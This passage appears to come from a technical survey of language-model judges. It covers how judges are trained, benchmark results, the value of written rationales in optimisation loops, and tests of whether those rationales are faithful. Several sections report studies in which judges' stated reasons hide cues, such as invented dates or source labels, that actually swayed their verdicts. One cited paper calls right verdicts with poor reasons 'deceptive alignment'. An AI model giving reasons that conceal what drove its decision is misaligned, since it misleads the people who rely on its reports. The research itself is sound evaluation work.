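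The judge received the instruction, both responses, a reference answer and one of 1,000 criteria, and learned to reproduce this feedback and then the verdict. The first and second responses won equally often, so the judge could not do well by always choosing the same position. Kim and colleagues also trained a second judge to grade single responses, then merged the two by combining their weights. The merged judge did both tasks better than a judge trained on both kinds of data together. On comparisons, it halved the gap between open judges and GPT-4.

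### Training a judge on verdicts

A judge trained to imitate GPT-4's written judgments also learns GPT-4's mistakes. Reinforcement learning only needs training data that labels which response should win. The judge writes its own reasons, and a program checks its verdict against the label.

Whitehouse and colleagues built 22,000 such pairs without human labelling. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the losing response was one that reached the wrong answer. For 17,000 everyday requests, a model altered the request and answered the altered version, so the losing response missed what the user had asked for. J1 receives a reward of 1 for choosing the right response and 0 otherwise. GRPO then reinforces the whole reply, so the reasoning changes even though only the verdict earns the reward. Adding a penalty for wrong verdicts or a reward for correct formatting did not improve results overall.

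A stricter version gives the reward only if the judge is right in both orders. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained this way got both orders right on 45.4% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 42.0% for the standard version. Whitehouse and colleagues trained another judge to score each response separately, rewarding it when the better response gets the higher score. Order cannot affect this judge, which was right on 57.7% of the pairs. At 70 billion parameters, this advantage on JudgeBench disappeared. Wang and colleagues also found that their small judges often did better with separate scores, whereas GPT-4o did better with comparisons.

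In 78% of groups in Raj and colleagues' training runs, every attempt chose the same side, so a reward of 1 or 0 would give GRPO no difference to learn from. Their judge therefore also scores both responses and states how strongly it prefers one. Choosing the right side earns 4 points, minus a penalty, called Huber loss, that grows as these three numbers move away from the labels. Under the usual definition of Huber loss, a judge that picks the right side but misses each number by one point earns 2.8. Attempts that agree on the winner can therefore earn different rewards. An unreadable verdict loses 8 points, more than any readable one can, so the judge always does better to answer in the required format. The labels came from Gemini Flash, another language model, so the training rewards agreement with that model's preferences.

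*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined imitation with reinforcement learning. Several strong models first judged pairs of chatbot answers independently, then discussed any disagreements. The researchers kept about 8,500 discussions that ended in the verdict human voters had given, and trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write such discussions by itself. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for the verdict, the quality of the discussion, efficiency and format. The efficiency penalty was heaviest when the discussion turned a correct initial majority into a wrong verdict.

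Judges can also be trained on labels for a specific concern, such as privacy. The judge in *PrivacyAlign* (2026) learns to predict which of two responses people prefer and whether each one leaks private information. It is not trained on people's written reasons.

A judge rewarded only for its verdict can earn the full reward for a right choice with bad reasons. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, therefore also train the judge to give well-supported reasons.

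### Current scores

JudgeBench contains difficult pairs of answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. RM-Bench tests whether a judge detects small differences in content and ignores differences in style. The table gives accuracy in percent. Random guessing gets 50% of single comparisons right, but only 25% of pairs right in both orders.

| Judge | Source | JudgeBench, single comparisons | JudgeBench, right in both orders | RM-Bench |
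|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, no judge training | Whitehouse and colleagues | – | 48.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, no judge training | Qian, Zhang and colleagues | 63.1 | 46.9 | 73.6 |
| J1, 8B | Whitehouse and colleagues | 57.3 | 42.0 | 73.4 |
| J1, 70B | Whitehouse and colleagues | 70.8 | 60.0 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts only | Sun and colleagues | – | 48.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | Sun and colleagues | – | 52.0 | 76.2 |
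| JudgePanel, 14B | Qian, Zhang and colleagues | 74.5 | 68.0 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron, 235B | Raj and colleagues | 87.4 (subset) | – | 87.3 |
| Gnani.AI judge, 26B | Raj and colleagues | 88.3 (subset) | – | 90.8 |

The best small judges of 2026 are well ahead of J1 and match or beat a much larger model on RM-Bench. The 26-billion-parameter judge leads the 235-billion-parameter one by the most on RM-Bench's hardest pairs, where the better answer has the less appealing style, with 86.4% against 77.4%. Gnani.AI, which built the smaller judge, has not released it, so other researchers cannot repeat the test.

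Small differences in scores between papers mean little. The same untrained Llama model scored 69.5% on RM-Bench in one paper and 73.6% in another. JudgeBench scores are even harder to compare, because Whitehouse and colleagues used 350 pairs, Qian, Zhang and colleagues used 620, and Raj and colleagues used a smaller subset with a limit on the length of replies.

Accuracy in both orders is the most relevant column for a loop that follows the two-order rule, because it gives the share of pairs on which the rule would return the right winner at the first attempt. That share is about two thirds for JudgePanel and just under half for the untrained Llama model.

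## What the rationale adds to the verdict

Even a correct verdict gives the proposer little information. A choice between two texts carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only when both texts are equally likely to win. Late in a search, when perhaps nine in ten candidates lose, a verdict carries less than half a bit on average. Ten verdicts can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, far fewer than the number of ways to rewrite the description of a water bottle.

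A rationale such as "buyers will want to know whether the lid leaks" singles out one change among thousands of possible ones. The Stanford AI Lab post gives the example of a judge who likes a cake's ganache but wants more cherries, and writes down only "4/5". The baker may have to bake many more cakes to find out about the cherries. The post argues that evaluators have usually done the reasoning by the time they give a score, so writing it down takes little effort compared with making another attempt.

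The argument works only if the reasons are informative. A long rationale contains many bits, but they don't help if it is false or would fit any text.

### Directional feedback

*The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments from 2023 on which kinds of feedback help a language model improve something. In its coffee example, "This coffee is too hot for me" is directional because it shows which way to change the coffee. A complaint that the temperature is "not quite right" identifies the problem but not whether the next cup should be hotter or colder, and a mark out of ten identifies neither the problem nor the direction.

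In one experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had ten steps to find the lowest point of each of four mathematical functions of two variables. The models saw only the points they had tried and the resulting values. Some runs also included feedback, which was either directional (the slope at the current point) or non-directional (which variable to change). Without feedback, GPT-3.5 often failed to find the lowest point, while GPT-4 made some progress from past values alone. Both improved with feedback, and their final answers were about as good as those of ordinary gradient descent.

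In another version, a model read the past attempts and wrote the feedback itself. This feedback worked better than none but was less informative than the true slope. A model's own advice can therefore help even when it adds no new measurement, at least if the model has accurate values to reason from.

Nie and colleagues then used the method to improve prompts for writing poems with a fixed number of syllables per line. The feedback listed each line's syllable count and whether to raise or lower it. A new prompt replaced the old one only if it scored at least as well. Feedback Descent has the same main parts but uses a comparison instead of a score.

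### The convergence analysis

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised search with directional feedback. Each artifact becomes a point z in a space with d dimensions, one for each way in which it can vary, and r(z) is its quality. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Quality changes smoothly. A constant L limits how quickly the slope, ∇r(z), can change from one point to the next.
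- The slope is steep wherever there is still much to gain: ½‖∇r(z)‖² ≥ μ(r(z*) − r(z)), where z* is the best point and μ is a positive constant. The search therefore can't get stuck at a point that is merely better than its neighbours.
- The rationale yields a direction v that is right on average, E[v] = α∇r(z) with α > 0, and its random error has a variance of at most σ²‖∇r(z)‖².

With a suitable step size, each round multiplies the expected distance from the best quality by at most

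1 − μα² / (L(α² + σ²)).

Suppose L/μ is 10 and α is 1. If the directions contain no error, each round closes at least 10% of the remaining gap, and 44 rounds are enough to reduce the gap to 1% of its initial size. If the error is as large as the signal (σ = 1), each round closes 5%, and the search needs 90 rounds. The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions, so an artifact that can vary in a thousand ways needs no more rounds than one that can vary in two.

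Lee and colleagues contrast this with a search that tries N random points around the best one and keeps the winner. In that search, the expected gap shrinks only in proportion to N^(−2/d), where d is the number of dimensions. Reducing the gap to 1% of its largest possible value takes about 100 points in two dimensions and more than six billion in ten.

A rationale often covers just one aspect of an artifact, such as the unicorn's horn. If each comment gives the slope in one randomly chosen dimension, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to d, the number of dimensions. Optimisation is then slower than with complete feedback but still much faster than random search.

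Lee and colleagues present these results as "motivation rather than rigorous guarantees" for text. A prompt can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount in a given direction, and nobody has shown that its quality varies smoothly. The assumption that the judge's errors average out is also doubtful, because a judge that always favours bold claims gives directions that are wrong on average, and more rounds don't correct this.

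The contrast also makes verdicts look weaker than they are, because random search ignores earlier results when picking points, while a comparison loop starts each round from the latest winner. On a simple bowl-shaped function like the one in the proof, the number of comparisons needed by methods that only compare nearby points grows roughly in proportion to d, not exponentially.

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory that suits text better because it needs no slopes. A learner that never sees the reward starts with many hypotheses about the task and drops those that contradict the feedback. The task's difficulty is the length of the longest series of attempts in which the value of each attempt can still be in doubt after feedback on the earlier ones. In one example, the learner must find a hidden chain of L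 reasoning steps, with S options for each step. The table shows how the difficulty grows in this example, ignoring constant factors.

| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty | With 5 steps and 10 options each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole chain is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | S × L | 50 |
| How to correct the first mistake | L | 5 |
| The whole correct chain | Constant | 1 |

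Xu and colleagues assume that the learner can interpret the feedback and that the feedback is unbiased. In their theory, random text has infinite difficulty because it rules out no hypotheses. Experiments are needed to determine how much a real judge's rationale helps.

### The molecule experiment

Lee and colleagues tested the value of feedback most thoroughly on molecules. They searched for ones that might bind to six proteins of medical interest: ADRB1, PGR, PPARA, PPARG, CDK2 and F2. Each search began with three simple molecules (acetamide, pentane and benzene) and ran for 1,000 steps. Docking software called Vina predicted the binding energy, typically between −3 and −12 kilocalories per mole, with lower values for stronger binding. A second measure, QED, rated drug-likeness from 0 to 1. The score combined the two:

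score = −Vina − 10 × (1 − QED).

The Stanford AI Lab post compares two molecules for ADRB1. The first has a Vina value of −6.8 and a QED of 0.824, so it scores about 5.04. The second is metoprolol, a common heart drug, which binds more strongly (−7.1) but has a QED of 0.714 and scores 4.24. The scores show only that the first molecule is better overall. The full feedback also shows that the first molecule lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that helps metoprolol attach to the protein. A chemist could keep the first molecule's main structure and add an amine.

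The table gives each method's average score over the six proteins.

| Method | How it searches | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback Descent | A language model reads feedback on past molecules | 9.908 |
| GP-BO | A statistical model of past scores picks the next molecule | 9.463 |
| Graph GA | A genetic algorithm recombines molecular structures | 9.096 |
| REINVENT | Reinforcement learning on text strings | 8.899 |
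| SMILES GA | A genetic algorithm on text strings | 8.589 |
| TextGrad | A language model reads feedback on the latest molecule only | 7.888 |
| Graph MCTS | A tree search over molecular structures | 7.548 |

Feedback Descent had the highest score of these methods on every protein. On three of the six, it also beat the best of the 260,000 molecules in the comparison database. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, it needed 3.8 times fewer docking calls than REINVENT on average. All the scores are software predictions of binding, not laboratory measurements.

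### Removing and scrambling the feedback

To find out what the feedback contributed, Lee and colleagues ran three reduced versions. In the first, the proposer was told only whether the newest molecule beat the previous one. In the second, it received no feedback, and the result was the best of many independent attempts. In the third, it received real feedback on other molecules.

| Protein | Full feedback | Verdict only | No feedback | Shuffled feedback |
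|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADRB1 | 10.623 | 5.863 | 6.190 | 6.604 |
| PGR | 9.615 | 8.779 | 8.619 | 8.385 |
| PPARA | 9.919 | 8.507 | 8.230 | 8.276 |
| PPARG | 10.187 | 7.998 | 8.633 | 6.780 |
| CDK2 | 9.803 | 9.439 | 8.300 | 8.793 |
| F2 | 9.300 | 8.420 | 8.793 | 7.993 |
| Average | 9.908 | 8.168 | 8.127 | 7.805 |

Full feedback beat the verdict alone by 1.74 points on average. Excluding one protein, ADRB1, reduces the gap to 1.14 points. The verdict alone was hardly better than no feedback, scoring higher on three proteins and lower on three.

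However, full feedback differed from verdict-only feedback in more than the rationale, because the proposer also received the numerical scores and a ranked list of the best molecules so far. Lee and colleagues don't report a version with scores but no chemical properties, which would have shown how much the text itself added.

The shuffled version is a better control because the proposer still received plenty of chemical text, but about the wrong molecules. Full feedback beat it on all six proteins, by 2.10 points on average, so the content of the feedback mattered. The evidence that shuffled feedback is worse than none is weaker, because it had the lower average but did better on three proteins. The full results also list the same value, 8.793 with a standard deviation of 0.921, for no feedback on F2 and shuffled feedback on CDK2, which suggests a copying error.

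A further test shuffled only part of the feedback, on three of the proteins.

| Protein | None shuffled | 25% shuffled | 50% shuffled | All shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADRB1 | 10.62 | 9.28 | 10.21 | 6.60 |
| PGR | 9.62 | 9.14 | 8.92 | 8.39 |
| PPARG | 10.19 | 8.16 | 8.75 | 6.78 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that performance "degrades gracefully". But on two of the three proteins, the search did better with half the feedback shuffled than with a quarter, so chance differences between runs must be large. They also write that the search still beat 99.9% of the database on PGR with 50% shuffled, but it scored 8.92, and beating 99.9% would require 9.26. The results do show that some correct feedback is better than none, and that shuffling even 25% of the feedback can substantially reduce performance.

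Lee and colleagues also checked whether the proposer followed the feedback. A judge model compared a new molecule with two sets of feedback, one real and one scrambled, and chose the set that the molecule followed more closely. It picked the real feedback in 81% of 400 comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The proposer was evidently using the feedback, although this test does not show that each change raised the score.

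### Measured facts and a model's opinion

The feedback in these experiments came from chemistry software and databases, and it gave the proposer facts that a language model could not reliably work out from a molecule's text string. A judge that compares two bottle descriptions takes no measurements, so its rationale contains only what it can infer from the texts and its instructions. The molecule results therefore show that informative text helps, but not that a model's unaided opinion does. Lee and colleagues used a judge model's opinion as feedback for drawings, but they report no test there with the rationales removed or shuffled.

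Accurate feedback may also matter less for optimising prompts than for optimising molecules. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet answer questions, compare its answers with the correct ones and revise its prompt. In some runs, they secretly replaced the correct answers with wrong ones. If feedback worked like a gradient, this should have made the prompt worse, but they found no significant drop in accuracy on science questions, logic puzzles or arithmetic with invented operators.

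They suggest that the feedback mostly produced general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers short enough to finish. Such advice can help even if the correction that prompted it was false. But a comment on one molecule's structure may be useless or harmful for another.

The experiment could easily have missed some effects. When every new prompt automatically replaced the old one, 30 runs per setting gave a 79% chance of detecting a large effect. When a new prompt first had to score better on validation questions, as in a loop with an incumbent, there were only five runs and a 12% chance of detecting a large effect.

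Feedback based on examples still had some value. Asking the model to improve its prompt without examples raised accuracy on the science questions and arithmetic. Adding feedback on actual answers raised arithmetic accuracy further. It also led to higher accuracy than the plain request on the logic puzzles when new prompts replaced old ones automatically.

### Whether proposers use good feedback

Even an accurate rationale helps only if the proposer can act on it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this under nearly ideal conditions. Five models from the Llama and Claude 3.7 families attempted nine sets of questions with known answers. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which was given the correct answer and a full solution where available, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The model then tried again, for up to ten rounds.

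These explanations helped much more than being told only that the answer was wrong. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, they raised the final accuracy of three Llama models by 26.7 to 33.3 percentage points. The gains on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, were 6.6 to 13.1 points.

All five models fell short of the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues estimate they could have reached by using all the valid feedback. The best were 15% to 25% below this level on AIME and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA. Models even failed on questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question. A model that crossed off each rejected option would need at most four attempts, but models often returned to the same one or two options.

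OpenAI's o4-mini classified the errors that Claude 3.7 had not corrected by the end, on four of the nine sets. It attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and up to 30.8% to faults in the feedback. Human annotators agreed with its labels 96% of the time. "Failure to use feedback" may be too harsh a label for some cases. In one example, Llama-4-Scout twice answers that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The feedback it receives is to check which crop came first, but the feedback cannot include the crop's name, so a model that doesn't know the answer has little to act on.

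Jiang and colleagues could not attribute the problem to the models' confidence, the familiarity of the topic or the number of reasoning steps. It helped to generate 25 answers and discard any that had already failed, but this did not close the gap.

In *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to the unicorn drawings, editing pictures written in TikZ, a drawing language. They collected 100 edit requests and tested 20 pairings of a proposer with a verifier that scored each edit and usually gave feedback. Each search ran for up to five rounds, and eight people rated the resulting images.

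The weaker proposer, Qwen3-VL-30B, began with 20 to 24 perfect edits. It reached 33 to 36 with feedback from Gemini 3 Flash, and 28 to 30 when it received only a score or a fixed message saying the edit had not been applied. Much of its gain therefore came from having another try.

As the proposer, Gemini 3 Flash began with about 75 perfect edits, and written feedback added only a few more. It did best, with 85, when it received only a score based on similarity to images that people had rated as perfect. This score ended the search once an edit was right, before another round could spoil it. In a comparison loop, an accurate verdict protects good work similarly, by keeping the incumbent.

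Reux and colleagues also examined 138 cases of feedback and what the proposer did next. The table lists the faults they found, with made-up examples based on a request to remove the teeth from a drawing of a shark.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong: describes something that isn't there | "Delete the second tail." (The shark has one tail.) |
| Wrong: misunderstands the request | "The teeth should be smaller." |
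| Correct but imprecise | "Part of the head still needs work." |
| Correct but gives no guidance | "The teeth are still visible." |
| Correct but incomplete | "Delete the upper teeth." (The lower teeth also remain.) |
| Correct but forgets the request | "The outline of the fin is uneven." |

Feedback that led to a perfect edit had most or all of four qualities: it was precise, complete, tied to the request and clear about what to change. But proposers sometimes ignored good feedback, or made changes with no useful effect on the picture, such as reformatting the code or shifting the whole drawing. This happened mostly with Qwen and is the main reason most revisions were no better than the previous version.

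Simple corrections are easier to follow. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash inserted one error into each of 2,000 answers, for example by swapping cause and effect, and wrote short comments like those a user might send. Two models then revised the answers, and a stronger model checked whether the error was gone.

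| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash: errors fixed | Qwen3-8B: errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Both models fixed more errors when the feedback was more specific, and the weaker model improved far more. The two middle rows come from a sample of 400 answers per model, so the small differences for Gemini are uncertain. In 1,000 cases with comments from real users, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less reliable because the automatic check agreed only weakly with human annotators on these conversations.

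A loop can still lose such a correction at the next verdict. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the inserted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only when given feedback, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the revisions made with and without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the corrected revision in only 54.6% of 205 cases. It had not seen the feedback, and the judge in Feedback Descent's algorithm doesn't see earlier rationales either. That judge could therefore recommend a correction in one round and fail to prefer the corrected version in the next.

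## Whether the rationale is true and explains the verdict

The proposer acts on the rationale, so false reasons can misdirect the search even when the verdict is right. A person checking the loop may also read the rationale as an account of how the judge decided. A rationale can be useful for one of these purposes but not the other.

Suppose the judge prefers the bottle description that mentions the leakproof lid. The table lists four questions to ask about the judge's rationale, with an example of failure for each.

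| Question | A rationale that fails |
|---|---|
| Are the stated facts true? | "Description 2 gives the bottle's weight." (It does not.) |
| Do they cover what matters? | "Description 2 is under 30 words." (True, but the lid goes unmentioned.) |
| Do they support the verdict? | "Description 1 answers more of the buyers' questions. Preferred: 2" |
| Did they produce the verdict? | "Description 2 mentions the lid." (True, but the judge would have picked whichever text came second.) |

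Anyone who has both texts can check a rationale's facts, its coverage and whether it supports the verdict. Reading alone can't establish its *faithfulness*, the degree to which it states what really determined the verdict, because a faithful rationale and an unfaithful one may have the same wording. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the judge's input and see whether the verdict and the reasons change together.

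### Comparing a judge's reasons with an expert's

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks the facts and coverage of judges' reasons by comparing them with those of human experts. The researchers, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, used HelpSteer3, a collection of response pairs for which experts had chosen a winner and explained why. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and dropped vague remarks and repetitions. The researchers kept only comparisons with three to seven points.

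Each judge had to list a fixed number of reasons, such as five, before its verdict. Another model then compared these with the expert's points and scored each match from 0 to 1. A reason can match only one point, so a judge gets little credit for a sweeping remark such as "Response A ignores the instructions", even if it touches on several of them. *Rationale consistency* is the average share of the expert's points that the judge found:

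RC = (1/N) × Σₖ (Sₖ / Hₖ)

Here N is the number of comparisons, Hₖ is the number of expert points in comparison k, and Sₖ is the highest total score that one-to-one matching allows.

In one comparison, a user asked for advertisements for "Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with a limit of 100, which the expert took to mean characters. The expert and two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, all preferred Response B, but for very different reasons.

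| The expert's point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the product's name, "Tips" | Missed | Found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit the format | Missed | Missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | Missed | Found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Found |

With four points to find, o3-mini scores 0 and o3 scores 0.75. o3-mini's stated reasons were that B had the heading "Under 100 Characters", used emoji and labelled its options clearly. All three are true, but the heading doesn't show that the advertisements are short enough, and o3-mini did not count their characters.

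The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4. Although o3-mini and o3 chose the right response about equally often, o3-mini scored almost 50% lower. Wang, Liu and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment", a term that usually describes a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. Their results show right answers with poor reasons, which a model can give without intending to deceive.

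The choice of matching model made little difference, as scores from a weaker and a stronger one agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.983). The ranking of judges was also similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons annotated by other people (rank correlation 0.85).

### When a different reason is also valid

A judge can score 0.4 even if all its reasons are true, because the expert may have overlooked something, or two people may prefer the same text for different, equally good reasons. Extra reasons don't lower the score directly, but when the list is limited to five, each valid reason that the expert didn't give takes the place of one that might have matched. It would help to know how many of one expert's points a second expert would find.

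In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) consider this objection to a similar measure, *spurious correctness*, which is the share of right verdicts whose rationale misses the decisive reason in a reference explanation. They argue that if many different reasons were equally valid, strong judges would often depart from the reference. But on the RewardBench 2 test set, this happened in only 3.4% of right verdicts from GPT-5 with extended reasoning and 4.8% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

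This answer is only partly convincing, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations for RewardBench 2 and decided whether each rationale matched them. The agreement may therefore partly reflect habits that language models share. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of all, 1.7%. On HelpSteer3, where the references summarise human reviews, the rates for the same two judges were 11.7% and 12.4%.

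These rates look far better than a rationale consistency of 0.4 partly because the measures test different things. A judge can identify the decisive reason and still miss most of an expert's other points.

### DeCert: checking the argument itself

DeCert, Sun and colleagues' method for training judges on their reasons, needs no reference explanation. It treats the rationale as an argument and gives it three scores between 0 and 1: *soundness* (whether its claims are true and follow from one another), *coverage* (whether it addresses the important issues) and *decision support* (whether the verdict follows from the rationale).

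DeCert measures soundness by splitting the rationale into claims and building a graph that links each claim to the claims it rests on. Each claim gets an initial score, the product of how well the evidence supports it and how well it follows from the claims beneath it. Its final score is the lowest initial score among the claim itself and all the claims it rests on, directly or indirectly, so a conclusion can't score higher than its weakest premise. The table applies this method to the bottle comparison, using made-up scores.

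| Claim | Rests on | Own score | Final score | Final score if the shop's facts include no leak test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Description 2 says the lid is leakproof | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2. The lid passed a leak test | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 3. Description 2 is as accurate as Description 1 | 1 and 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 4. Description 2 answers more of the buyers' questions | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

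Without the leak test, claim 3's score drops to 0.1 even though its logic is unchanged. To calculate soundness, DeCert then takes the lowest claim score for each criterion, raises it to the power of that criterion's weight, and multiplies the results. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.5, answering buyers' questions 0.3 and length 0.2. Soundness is 1.0^0.5 × 0.9^0.3 × 1.0^0.2, or about 0.97, and it falls to about 0.31 without the leak test. Length scores 1.0 because the rationale makes no claim about it, and DeCert doesn't count silence as a false statement.

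Coverage measures how well the rationale addresses the issues that should decide the comparison. Another model reads the texts and the criteria, but not the rationale, and lists up to six of these issues, each with an importance from 1 to 3. If it lists the lid (3) and the length (1), and claim 4 fully addresses the lid, coverage is 3 × 0.9 / (3 + 1), or about 0.68.

Decision support is scored by giving the worst possible value to any criterion the rationale leaves open. Each criterion has a value from −1 to 1, with positive values favouring the chosen text. Accuracy is a tie (0), and the chosen text does better on buyers' questions (1). The rationale leaves length open, so length counts as −1. The weighted total is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.1, which is above zero, so the verdict holds even in the worst case. Rescaling the total to run from 0 to 1 gives a decision support score of 0.55.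 The overall quality is the cube root of the product of the three scores, about 0.71.

Sun and colleagues give a real example in which two rationales reach the same correct verdict. The question was how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A gave the right answer, 6.62 hours, while Response B converted units incorrectly and gave about five minutes. One rationale identified the mistake and scored 0.94 for soundness and 1.00 for coverage. The other described the five-minute answer as "factually correct" and favoured A mainly for its presentation. It scored 0.23 for soundness and 0.50 for coverage. Both scored 1.00 for decision support because both supported A.

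To test the scores, Sun and colleagues damaged 2,000 judgements. Inventing evidence clearly lowered soundness in 90.5% of cases, and reversing the verdict lowered decision support in 95.5%. Removing important reasons was harder to detect, lowering coverage in only 64.1%. The combined score also fell in about a fifth of cases when the researchers merely added true but irrelevant details.

Coverage is the weakest part because it depends on the list of issues, which GPT-4o-mini wrote for the experiments. On 500 comparisons that people had annotated, its lists included 29% of the issues the annotators had listed, and 32% of the issues it listed matched theirs. DeCert therefore still relies on an opinion about what matters, which now comes from a model, and a judge can lose marks for giving a valid reason that isn't on the model's list.

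### Good arguments for wrong verdicts

A rationale can clearly support a verdict that is wrong. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human verdicts and reasons for 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages and compared them with the output of twelve judges. Readers also saw 390 of the judges' rationales without the question or the responses. When the judge's verdict differed from the human one, readers could tell what the judge had chosen from 87% of the rationales, while 2% pointed to the human choice. Some of these disagreements may not be errors by the judge, because each human verdict was a single annotator's choice, though a second person reviewed it.

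Agreement between a judge's reasons and its verdict is also poor evidence that the reasons are faithful. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges assess single answers against set criteria and write a critique either before or after the verdict. In seven of eight settings, the critique supported the verdict more often when it was written after the verdict, and so could not have influenced it. A developer who selects judges for this agreement may therefore get judges that are good at justifying choices they have already made.

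### Changing the labels and watching the reasons

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested faithfulness by attaching invented labels to texts. In one experiment, six judges compared pairs of responses, one labelled 1950 and the other 2025. The researchers then swapped the dates without changing the texts. A judge that ignored the dates would choose the same text both times, and a faithful judge that used them would mention them in its explanation.

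The dates influenced most judges' choices without appearing in their reasons. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku picked the first text 71 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, but its reasons never mentioned dates. GPT-4o's reasons didn't mention them either, though the dates shifted its choices by 16 points on creative writing and 30 on factual answers. On factual answers, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3-235B in 57%, but the dates still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points respectively. On creative writing, these two judges hardly mentioned the dates.

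The judges' stated reasons may well have been true of the texts they chose, but the reasons left out something that had affected the choice. The test can only detect influences that the researchers thought to vary, so a judge that passes it may still be unfaithful.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) also measured how the explanations changed. They gave five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of summaries of 1,000 documents. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries with the same meaning, so neither should have been much better. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The labels said that one summary came from a language model and the other from an older kind of program. There were five conditions:

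- *Blind:* no labels.
- *Truth:* labels presented as correct.
- *Flip:* the same labels, swapped.
- *Placebo:* a credible badge that carries no information.
- *Reveal-After:* swapped labels for a first verdict, then the Truth labels for a second.

Tapwal and colleagues measure *outcome anchoring* by comparing the verdicts in each labelled condition with those in Blind. The score is the share of the total shift in verdicts that goes towards the summary the label favours. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, chose summary 1 in 470 of 1,000 Blind comparisons and 860 of 1,000 with Truth labels. The whole shift was towards the favoured summary, so the score is 1.

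*Rationale anchoring* concerns cases where the verdict stayed the same. The researchers turned each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and measured the distance between the labelled and Blind versions:

δ = (1 − cos θ) / 2

Here θ is the angle between the two embeddings, and δ runs from 0 (same direction) to 1 (opposite directions). Another measure was how often an explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other label.

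In Reveal-After, judges with an ordinary prompt changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. Explanations changed greatly even when verdicts did not, with an average δ of about 0.75 to 0.81. The wording of the explanations matched the favoured label in about 43% of cases for Mistral-7B and 25% to 35% for Llama, but in at most about 10% for the other three judges.

Some of these figures need caution, because a δ of 0.75 means the embeddings point in largely opposite directions, which would be very unusual for two explanations of the same choice. The reported values may instead be another measure that Tapwal and colleagues define, the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount.

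Judges with the ordinary prompt chose summary 1 in 750 to 1,000 of 1,000 comparisons under both Truth and Flip, compared with 460 to 550 under Blind. Adding labels therefore affected the verdicts, but apparently not through the labels' content, because judges who followed the labels should have moved to summary 2 when the labels were swapped.

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations, and may not edit them later. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone, and the scores determine the verdict. With this method, only 5% to 22% of verdicts changed in Reveal-After. However, these judges declared a tie in 82% to 94% of Blind comparisons, while judges with the ordinary prompt never did. Ties were usually right for these pairs, but a judge that nearly always declares a tie has few preferences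 for a label to change. An optimisation loop would also need the judge to recognise real improvements, which this test could not measure because the summaries were nearly identical.

Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only summaries, reported no confidence intervals or repeated runs, and did not have people validate the explanation measures. They describe stability under changed labels as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

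In a complementary test, Sun and colleagues edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important issue changed, for example by correcting an error, and checked whether the rationale's assessment of that issue also changed. It did in 64.5% of cases for an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B judge and in 88.9% for one trained with DeCert. The trained judge's reasons therefore depend more on the text it is judging, but Sun and colleagues note that this does not show that the reasons reflect how it decides.

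### Training judges on their reasons

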